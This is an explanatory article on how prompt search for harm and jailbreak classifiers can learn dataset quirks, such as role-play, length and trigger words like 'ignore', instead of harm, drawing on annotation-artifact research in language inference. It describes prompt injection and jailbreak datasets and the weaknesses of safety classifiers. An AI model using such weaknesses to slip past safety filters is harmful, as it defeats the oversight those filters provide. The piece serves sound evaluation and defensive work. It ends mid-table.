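# When prompt search for harm classifiers learns labeling quirks instead of harm

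## Harm classifiers, labels and prompt search

A harm classifier decides whether a text is harmful, or whether to block it. Developers use these classifiers to screen what users send to chatbots and other AI products, and what the model sends back. Some classifiers are models trained for the task. Others are general language models instructed by a written prompt, and software can search for the best prompt automatically by testing different wordings on examples that people have already labeled. The software selects the wording that best reproduces the labels. Reproducing the labels is not quite the same as recognizing harm, because labels also reflect how people wrote, collected and annotated the examples.

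Suppose an engineer has a few hundred messages, half of them labeled "jailbreak", meaning an attempt to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, and hardly any of the ordinary messages do. The search software tries a prompt with the rule "flag role-play" and keeps the rule because the score rises. The prompt also scores well on more messages from the same collection. In use, it blocks a novelist who wants a scene between two smugglers. It passes a plainly worded question about how to poison a reservoir, because the question involves no role-play.

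This engineer is imaginary, but a real collection of attacks is likely to contain a lot of role play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, lists it among the most used ways of attacking a model. Role-play prompts can easily be harmless, though. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, then put both inside the same role-play templates, so a classifier that relied only on the template could not tell them apart.

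Rules of this sort also appear in real searches. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, ran a search on part of Aegis 2.0, a public set of user prompts with safety labels. Their software wrote a set of guidance files and code to choose among them, rather than a single prompt. It produced a more careful role-play rule than the engineer's, treating role play as unsafe when it comes with harmful content and an attempt to override the model's rules. Its rule about length was cruder. If a question has fewer than ten words and no specific harm keywords, the code treats it as safe and shows the model only guidance about safe content. The ten-word cutoff very likely reflects that dataset rather than harm itself, but Ye and colleagues did not test this. The keyword condition may also catch much of what the length rule would otherwise let through.

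### What a harm classifier takes in and returns

A harm classifier's input is a text, sometimes with other material needed to judge it. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used four datasets in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Depending on the dataset, the model read a user's message, a passage from an outside document that might hide instructions, or an assistant's reply along with the information it must not disclose. The model then output one word, BLOCK or ALLOW.

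All of this came from a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the text. The prompt for user messages began as four short lines that told the model to block "if the message looks like an attack or tries to trick the system" and to allow whatever looked like a normal request. A first version like this, the starting point for a search, is called the seed prompt. Nobody changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

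Training a classifier means changing its parameters. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made the classifier of that name. Meta started with a seven-billion-parameter language model and trained it further on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, keeping the rest for evaluation. The labels came from Meta's red team, people who attack AI systems to test them. Llama Guard takes in a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the conversation. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", the categories violated. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, is a far smaller model that only sorts inputs into attacks and ordinary messages. Jawad and colleagues point out that developers have to relabel data and train again to change what a classifier of that kind blocks. Developers can change a prompt in a minute,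 although small edits to it can shift the verdicts.

Prompted classifiers can be quite good before anyone tunes them. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models directly whether inputs were harmful, and each model's average F1 over five datasets was between 0.83 and 0.87. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are labeled harmful, with recall, the share of texts labeled harmful that the classifier flags.

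### Two error rates

A classifier that labels inputs as malicious or harmless can miss an attack, which may damage the system or harm the people it serves, or block a harmless message, which annoys someone. The missed-attack rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier lets through, and the benign pass rate is the share of harmless inputs that it lets through. Developers want a low missed-attack rate and a high benign pass rate.

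Jawad and colleagues measured both on Deepset, a public collection of direct attacks and ordinary requests. Their test portion held 55 attacks and 77 harmless messages, and the counts below come from applying the published rates to these totals. Two of the three classifiers are prompts for the same model, gpt-4o-mini, found by different search programs. GEPA optimizes for average accuracy, while CRISP optimizes for passing as many harmless messages as possible with missed attacks under a set limit, here 10%.

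| Classifier | Attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless messages passed (of 77) | Missed-attack rate | Benign pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from GEPA | 9 | 73 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Prompt from CRISP | 1 | 64 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Prompt Guard | 4 | 11 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The GEPA prompt gives 119 correct verdicts and the CRISP prompt 118, but they make different errors. GEPA misses nine attacks, while CRISP misses one but blocks nine more harmless messages than GEPA does. Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how much it matters if users are annoyed by wrongly blocked messages. Accuracy hides this tradeoff because it counts every error equally. A single error rate can also mislead. Prompt Guard has an excellent missed-attack rate, but it blocks 66 of the 77 harmless messages.

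Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, drew their examples from a dataset of 6,142 prompts, 666 of them jailbreaks. A classifier that passed every prompt would be right on 89% of that dataset but would miss every jailbreak. They avoided this problem by balancing the two classes before they began.

### Propose, score, keep, repeat

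A prompt optimizer is software that automatically proposes prompts, scores them against labeled examples and selects the best. It needs a seed prompt and a measure of success. It scores its current prompts, keeps the most promising, has a language model write similar ones, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes roughly this scheme. Optimizers differ widely in how they generate new wordings.

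The prompt search in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used 100 to 300 labeled examples, half for finding mistakes and half for choosing among candidate prompts. In each round, a language model revised the current prompt using the examples that prompt had gotten wrong, producing several new versions. The search kept whichever version did best on the other half. After at most three rounds, it scored the remaining prompt on a separate test set.

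The software compares the classifier's verdicts with the labels and has no separate measure of harm. It counts any disagreement as a mistake, even when the label is wrong. If a rule about role play or length makes more verdicts match the labels, the software keeps it, just as it would keep a better definition of harm.

Prompt search does raise scores. With 50 training examples, Lemos and colleagues raised a jailbreak detector's accuracy from 82.9% to 93.2%. Those percentages are consistent with seven errors before tuning and three after, on a little over forty messages each time. The hosting service's content filter blocked the rest of the 50 test prompts. The improvement therefore amounts to about four messages. The software changed only the worked examples in the prompt, so there is no new written rule that might help explain why those four were classified correctly.

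### What a label can reflect

A text may be labeled "unsafe" because it is harmful, meaning it could do damage or help someone do damage, or because a written policy forbids it. The label may also partly reflect a labeling quirk, a pattern that predicts the label because of how people wrote, collected or annotated the data rather than because of harm.

A step in Llama Guard's training gives the clearest example of a label that follows policy rather than harm. Inan and colleagues took examples that violated some category, deleted that category from the list of forbidden ones, and changed the label to "safe". The text was as harmful as before, but the new label was correct because the model's task was to apply whatever list it received. Developers may want this behavior, since a medical company and a games company need different lists.

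A labeling policy can be hard to distinguish from a labeling quirk. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) tuned a jailbreak detector on 452 labeled examples. They defined a jailbreak as a strategy for getting an AI to break its own rules. One message labeled "jailbreak" asks for a list of common child grooming techniques for a school project. The topic is grave, but a teacher might want the same list, and the message contains no apparent strategy for getting the AI to break its rules. The annotator may have taken the school project for a pretext, which would fit the definition, or annotators may have marked anything on that topic as a jailbreak, but the label alone doesn't show which.

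Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort the reasons annotators disagree into failures to carry out the task, unclear policy wording, and real differences in values. As an example of the first, they note that many safety datasets pair a user's request with a model's reply but allow only one label. Annotators told to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange instead, and so label a polite refusal of a vile request "unsafe". An isolated mistake of this kind is noise, but it becomes a labeling quirk when annotators make it regularly, because the vileness of the request then predicts the label of the reply.

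Unclear wording can also produce regularities in the labels. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some, so each annotator has to decide. Oesterling and colleagues trained simple, readable models to imitate individual annotators. Using only a list of safety-related concepts present in each text, the models matched the labels of AI annotators more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with each annotator following a stable rule of its own, though some of the match must come from plain harm that any annotator would see. Such judgment calls are common enough to affect scores. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another trained classifier, reports that a substantial portion of its apparent misses had debatable labels, where "safe" was a reasonable or even better verdict. An optimizer would treat all of these as errors to fix.

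Label noise means labeling errors with no pattern, and the usual remedy is more data. More data makes the problem worse when the errors follow a pattern, as they do with a quirk. If a random tenth of the labels in a collection are wrong, a prompt that recognizes harm perfectly agrees with 90% of them, and another prompt can beat it only by luck, which becomes less likely as the collection grows. Suppose instead that the wrong tenth consists entirely of harmless role-play messages that annotators marked as attacks, and that all the other role play in the collection is genuine attacks. The perfect prompt still scores 90%, but adding "flag role-play" to it raises the score to 100%. With twenty examples, there is about a one-in-eight chance that none of the mislabeled messages appear and the two prompts tie. With two thousand, the worse prompt scores higher practically every time.

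Adding annotators also helps mainly with errors they don't share. Inan and colleagues mention that a strict majority vote reduces noise in ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with AI. If three people each err independently on a tenth of the texts, the majority errs on about 3%. But if all three share a habit that causes errors, the majority will make those errors too. Oesterling and colleagues raise a related objection, that majority voting lumps together kinds of disagreement that call for different responses.

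*Competency Problems* (2021) describes a statistical test for words that correlate with a label. For each word, the test counts the texts that contain it and finds the share of them that carry that label. In a balanced collection, a word unrelated to the label should have a share near one half, and chance deviations shrink with the square root of the count. A share of 60% is one standard error away from one half after 25 texts and ten standard errors away after 2,500. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, but the larger sample makes it much easier for a statistician or an optimizer to detect. The test assumes that no single word should predict the label, which is only partly suitable for harm. Some words really are more common in harmful texts, so a correlation the test finds may reflect harm rather than a labeling quirk.

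### The question about a higher score

When a tuned prompt scores higher than its seed, only part of the gain may come from recognizing harm better. For accuracy, the gain is the number of texts whose verdict changed to match the label, minus the number whose verdict changed from matching to not matching. One of these texts counts toward better recognition of harm if the new verdict would stay the same after someone rewrote the text to remove the suspicious feature and keep the harm, and would flip if they removed the harm and kept the feature. Other verdicts may have changed because the prompt now fits the written policy more closely, which is often what the developer wanted. Verdicts may also have changed because of a labeling quirk, or because the model now answers in the right format.

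F1 scores alone reveal little about what a model learns from prompt search. In Ye and colleagues' search on an Aegis 2.0 task, F1 for a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.54 to 0.80, above the 0.72 of Llama Guard 3. Yet when Yang and colleagues asked the same model only whether inputs were harmful, it averaged 0.85 over five datasets, including Aegis 2.0. The tasks are not comparable, because Ye and colleagues also required the model to name the kind of violation, from a list that included plagiarism and unauthorized advice. Still, the model could probably recognize harm before the search, which more likely taught it how this dataset assigns labels. F1 would rise the same way whether those labels reflected a deliberate policy or an accident of data collection.

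## What language inference datasets revealed about labels

Years before anyone searched for harm prompts, researchers had closely studied unintended patterns from data collection in natural language inference. This task is to decide how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

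One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" because it mentions a woman and two men. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral because she could be selling them for another reason.

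Crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. The label therefore came first, and the worker made up a sentence to fit it. SNLI contains about 570,000 labeled pairs. A later dataset, MultiNLI, has over 400,000 pairs collected the same way, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

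### Guessing the label without the premise

Nobody can do this task properly from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier only on the hypotheses, using single words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right.

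Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe building one by keeping only one part of the input in the training and test examples, then training a new model and testing it. If the model does much better than guessing, something in that part predicts the label.

In SNLI, much of the link between a hypothesis's wording and its label came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. They often wrote entailed hypotheses by making the caption vaguer, so "instrument", "animal" and "outdoors" all predict entailment. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a plausible detail, such as "tall" or "favorite". For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that people were sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. "Cat" also predicts contradiction,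 probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

The length of the hypothesis also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

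The instructions may have started some of these habits. Their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." The words "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

This can happen even when every label is correct. "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool. But *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a recount in which every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label contradiction, so a classifier can get those items right without the caption. Someone checking the labels one at a time would find nothing to correct, because the pattern appears only when many examples are counted together.

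Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much these cues had inflated the scores of models that get both sentences. They called a test item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled it correctly and "hard" otherwise. The best of the three two-sentence models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Stronger models narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) sorted items by whether telltale phrases in the hypothesis pointed to the right label. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, scored 98.9% when the phrases pointed to the right label and 75.8% when they pointed to a wrong one.

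Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. The lower accuracy on hard items is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because those items may be harder for other reasons. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would also get every hard item wrong, but theirs got almost three quarters of them right.

### Other datasets, other writers

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only classifier beat always guessing the most common label. Relative to that baseline, the gains were largest on the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses, SNLI (35 percentage points) and MultiNLI (20). In the other eight, people had only judged ready-made pairs, or software had converted data from another task. The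 classifier gained 4 to 21 points on four of those eight and nothing on the rest.

The four datasets that look clean are also the four smallest. None has more than about 10,000 pairs, while each of the others has at least 25,000, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. There is some evidence for this in SICK, one of the four. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks an item with a given label above an item without it) was 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so SICK's hypotheses do contain cues, though fairly weak ones.

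A partial-input baseline can also miss a cue that is spread over both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the word "camera", the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, but the word alone doesn't show that this boy isn't crying.

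Researchers still use the hypothesis-only baseline as evidence that new datasets are sound. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents inference items on Southeast Asian culture, reports that two models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It takes this as a sign that the data are free of simple cues. But the models seem to have answered from a prompt, without training on these hypotheses. If so, they had no chance to learn which words go with which label, and their low scores are little evidence of whether such words exist.

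Individual writers also leave traces in their examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whose questions came from 84 and 132 crowd workers. Adding the writer's identity to a model's input raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. When trained to identify the writer from the text alone, the model did well on the most prolific writers of both question sets, with F1 around 0.8 or higher for several, but had trouble with MultiNLI's.

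In their last test, Geva and colleagues kept some writers out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Because unseen writers might have written harder questions, the researchers then moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which suggests that the model had lacked exposure to the writer's style. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed. The writer effect is therefore well supported for question answering but weak for inference, perhaps because MultiNLI has far more examples and more writers, with the work spread more evenly among them.

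### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training captions. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for the human-written pairs.

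They then trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each source and tested it on all four. The table gives the percentage of labels each classifier got right. Guessing would get about 33%.

| Source of training hypotheses | Tested on crowd workers' | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
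| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

All three models left stronger cues than people did. GPT-4's labels were slightly more accurate than the crowd workers' and also much easier to guess. The most common phrase in its contradictions was "swimming in a pool", which appears in more than 10,000 of them, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often.

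The cues also carry over from one writer to another. A classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have followed some of the crowd workers' habits more consistently than they did. Some of the overlap may come from the shared captions and instructions. For example, "sitting" and "couch" appear in the instructions' sample contradiction, and both predict the contradiction label in Mistral's data. A classifier tested on another model's examples may therefore still be able to use the cues it learned from the first model's.

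### Whether a model uses the cue

A classifier trained only on hypotheses has to use whatever in them predicts the label, but a model given both sentences can also use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) raised this objection to the work above in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* and tested it by editing premises. They took items that simple classifiers had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one SNLI item, a girl walks an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the edited premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is entailed.

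RoBERTa, trained on unedited SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, while a word-counting classifier that was also given both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa had clearly learned to use the premise. But it had scored 91% on ordinary items, and only 42% when the edit changed neutral to entailment, so the cues may still have influenced its answers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a different cue, the word overlap between the two sentences. In MultiNLI's training data, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is entailment in 2,158 cases and something else in 261. A model that always answered "entailment" in these cases would be right 89% of the time. On a test set drawn from the same data, its results would be hard to distinguish from those of a model that understood the sentences.

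McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which overlap is always high but only half the hypotheses follow from their premises. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept." BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. On HANS, it scored at least 95% when the overlap rule gave the right answer, but only 4% to 16%, depending on the type of overlap, when the rule gave the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so the half where the rule fails isn't inherently harder.

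This answers the objection for one cue and the models tested. An ordinary test score shows only that a model could be using a cue. HANS makes the cue and the correct label disagree, so the model's answers show which one it follows. The result is also consistent with Srikanth and Rudinger's, because overlap depends on both sentences. A hypothesis-only classifier could never find it, and a model can pay attention to the premise and still use it badly. The weakness has also been found beyond the one training run in 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still averages only about 1% to 10% on the items where overlap misleads.

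The problem lay more in the training data than in BERT. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT labeled nearly all of HANS correctly. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT did well on some of those types but scored zero on others.

How strongly a cue predicts the label is a poor guide to whether a model will use it. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with random ones, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. They then counted how often models that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed their answer. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, part of the input predicts the label even more strongly, yet models trained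 on it changed their answers at least 97% of the time after the same kind of swap.

### From inference labels to harm labels

The finding that applies most directly to harm data is that when examples are written to fit a label, their wording gives clues to that label. If a developer asks a red team for attacks, or asks a language model for a thousand jailbreaks and a thousand ordinary requests, the label again comes before the text. The telltale words will be different, but there is no obvious reason why attack writers would have fewer habits than caption writers. The argument is weaker for messages that people sent for their own purposes and annotators labeled later, because the senders weren't writing to fit a label. The annotators may still have had habits of their own.

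The partial-input baseline is harder to apply to harm classifiers. In language inference, a hypothesis without its premise shouldn't reveal the label, so a high score from the hypothesis alone suggests labeling quirks. A harm classifier usually has just one text, which is supposed to reveal the label, so a high score may simply come from words that do indicate harm. Applying the test to harm data requires choosing a part of the text that shouldn't be enough to determine the label.

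Even in inference, a classifier can guess labels correctly without the premise when nothing is wrong with the data. Poliak and colleagues found their 21-point gain on a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The first is true and the second false whatever the premise is, so the classifier was partly using facts about the world.

A prompted model also differs from the classifiers in most of these experiments, which learned the task from the labels and so could learn anything that predicted the labels as part of the task. A general language model can already recognize a good deal of harm before it gets any labels, and that may protect it from learning quirks.

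*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) offers some support for this from another task, which is to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. In one dataset, the way its creators inserted errors meant that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. After Xu and Gao trained Qwen3-8B on the labels, it found nearly every error, but its accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points when they filled in reasoning for the later steps. Before training, the same change had lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points. GPT-4.1, also untrained on these labels, lost about 4 points, but it had found only 59% of the errors before the change.

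Prompt search falls between these cases, because it brings information from the labels into the prompt without training the model. Elazar and colleagues tested a similar case by putting labeled examples in GPT-3's prompt. GPT-3 changed its answer for 93% of the swapped MultiNLI premises when it had no examples but only 62% when it had nine, even though its ordinary accuracy had gone up. This result may not hold widely, because GPT-3 may have memorized parts of MultiNLI, and the larger Flan-T5 models showed no such drop, though they were given at most three examples.

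Written rules can also counteract a cue. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), adding a plain-language statement of the task's principle to training improved LLaMA and Qwen models' scores on HANS, mostly on items where word overlap points to the wrong label.

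## Cues other than harm in safety datasets

A text's wording, layout and origin, and the habits of its labeler, can all predict whether it is labeled harmful in a safety dataset. Researchers have measured these cues mainly in classifiers trained on the labels, so their results may not apply to prompted models.

### Annotators' habits

In 2019, Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic comments, scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic. The second sentence is as harmless as the first in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and trace the problem to the labels that such tools learn from.

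Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers. One has about 25,000 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000 marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in the dialect. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with "hate speech", the more serious label in the first collection, was slightly negative.

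Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, 94% against 88%, presumably because annotators had called most of those tweets offensive and the classifier labeled them the same way. Someone who checked only the accuracy for each group would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English and missed its higher false positive rate.

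Some of this comes from what annotators don't know about the speaker. Sap and colleagues had new workers judge 1,351 of the tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its estimated dialect or read instructions to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet said yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race. The tweets were the same, so the extra information must have changed the answers, although some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

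How researchers gathered the tweets may also have contributed. The first collection began with a search for about 1,000 terms from an online hate speech list. Some words that are insults elsewhere are friendly within the dialect, so a search like this can return an unrepresentative sample of the dialect before anyone labels it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a model may learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even if every annotation is correct. The correlations alone can't show whether the cause is bad labels, a skewed sample, or a real difference in toxicity. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, but acknowledge that testing this would require deep knowledge of how each community uses profanity.

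*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that a later study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English. The review also covers a follow-up to the annotation experiment, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that the annotators' own race made no difference to those ratings. Recruiting a more racially mixed group of annotators might therefore not be enough to remove this bias.

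Names for groups of people can become cues too. If most of the comments that mention Muslims in a dataset are abusive, a classifier may flag "My neighbor is Muslim and she fixed my bike." The review credits a 2018 study with showing this effect and proposing to measure it on artificial sentences.

The largest comparison of annotators here is *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025), which used 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to social media posts. Giorgi and colleagues compared how different groups labeled the same posts and found widespread differences, which depended on traits of both the annotators and the people the posts were about. Each post had only three or four labels on average, so its final label could depend on who labeled it. They also asked language models to label posts while playing people with given traits, and found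 that the models' biases differed from those of the human annotators. Replacing people with AI annotators may therefore change the biases in a dataset without removing them.

### Working out an annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues designed their models of individual annotators so that people could read them as explicit rules. They had GPT-4o list every safety-relevant word or phrase in BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and model replies, and then merged the list into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. Each annotator's model labels a text safe unless its concepts indicate otherwise. One version adds up a weight for each concept, while the other uses a list of rules such as "unsafe if the text contains both A and B, or contains C".

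In a test of the method, GPT-4o was told to label texts as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The rules fitted to each set of labels didn't rely on the topic treated as safe. For five AI annotators without such instructions, the fitted models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels, depending on the annotator and dataset, so the "over 80%" in the paper's abstract describes only the better results. On the WildGuardMix dataset, the lists of rules identified only about half to three fifths of the texts that the annotators had labeled unsafe.

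The findings about people come from DICES, a set of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 people labeled every conversation, giving 43,050 labels, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The annotators' task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels and found three habits that the experts didn't share:

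- Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user was hostile, even though the reply was fine.
- Some marked a reply unsafe if it changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said.
- Some marked follow-up questions about a harmful topic as unsafe.

If a user complains bitterly about immigrants and the chatbot asks "What makes you say that?", the last group might call the reply unsafe. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy doesn't cover these cases, and objecting to follow-up questions or a change of subject is a reasonable reading of it.

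With only 350 labels per person, some of the individual rules may be flukes. Differences between groups can also depend on very specific cases. One of the rules that set college-educated annotators apart picked out a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. They labeled the conversation unsafe, while people with less education labeled it safe.

### Benchmarks with different policies

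Annotators can follow one rule consistently within a dataset while another dataset uses a different rule. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converts seven well-known benchmarks into a single task, deciding whether to flag a text, and keeps each benchmark's original labels.

| Benchmark | What the classifier judges | What it should flag |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt and a reply | Any of 14 kinds of harm |
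| XSTest | A user's prompt | Prompts written as unsafe counterparts to safe ones |
| Ethics | A described action | Immoral actions |
| WildGuard | A prompt, sometimes a disguised one | Harmful prompts |
| Aegis | A prompt or a conversation | Unsafe conversations |
| ToxiChat | A query or a dialogue | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a group | Statements that people rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for toxicity |

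The datasets also assign labels differently. ToxiGen's labels are people's ratings, and Hu leaves out statements with the middle score of 3. Aegis combines several judgments, and in XSTest the label depends on the type of prompt. The sentence "I told my boss I was sick and went to the beach" probably describes something immoral by the standard of Ethics, but it is not toxic. Tuning a prompt on Ethics might therefore lead the classifier to flag it, while tuning on ToxiChat would not encourage this.

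Careless labeling doesn't seem to explain these differences. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 texts from six of the benchmarks, following each benchmark's own policy. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models may have seen some of these public datasets in training, which would inflate the agreement, but the labels still appear to follow the stated policies fairly closely. Learning a benchmark's policy is useful if the developer wants to apply that policy, but the policy is a dataset quirk if the developer wants a general harm classifier.

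### Templates and trigger words

Attacks in a dataset can share wording because the people who write them borrow from one another, and because software can turn one template into thousands of examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined defenses against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. The attacks in the training data were mostly of a few obvious kinds, such as telling the model to ignore an earlier message. The word "ignore" therefore predicts an attack in that data, although a programmer may also ask whether they can ignore a warning in some code.

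Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject to test whether classifiers flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and took the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words with no clear connection to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and people checked that all of them were safe.

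The table gives the results in percent for five classifiers built to detect injections, for Llama Guard 3, and for GPT-4o with a prompt.

| Classifier | Ordinary harmless texts passed | NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 26.8 | 0.9 | 97.1 |
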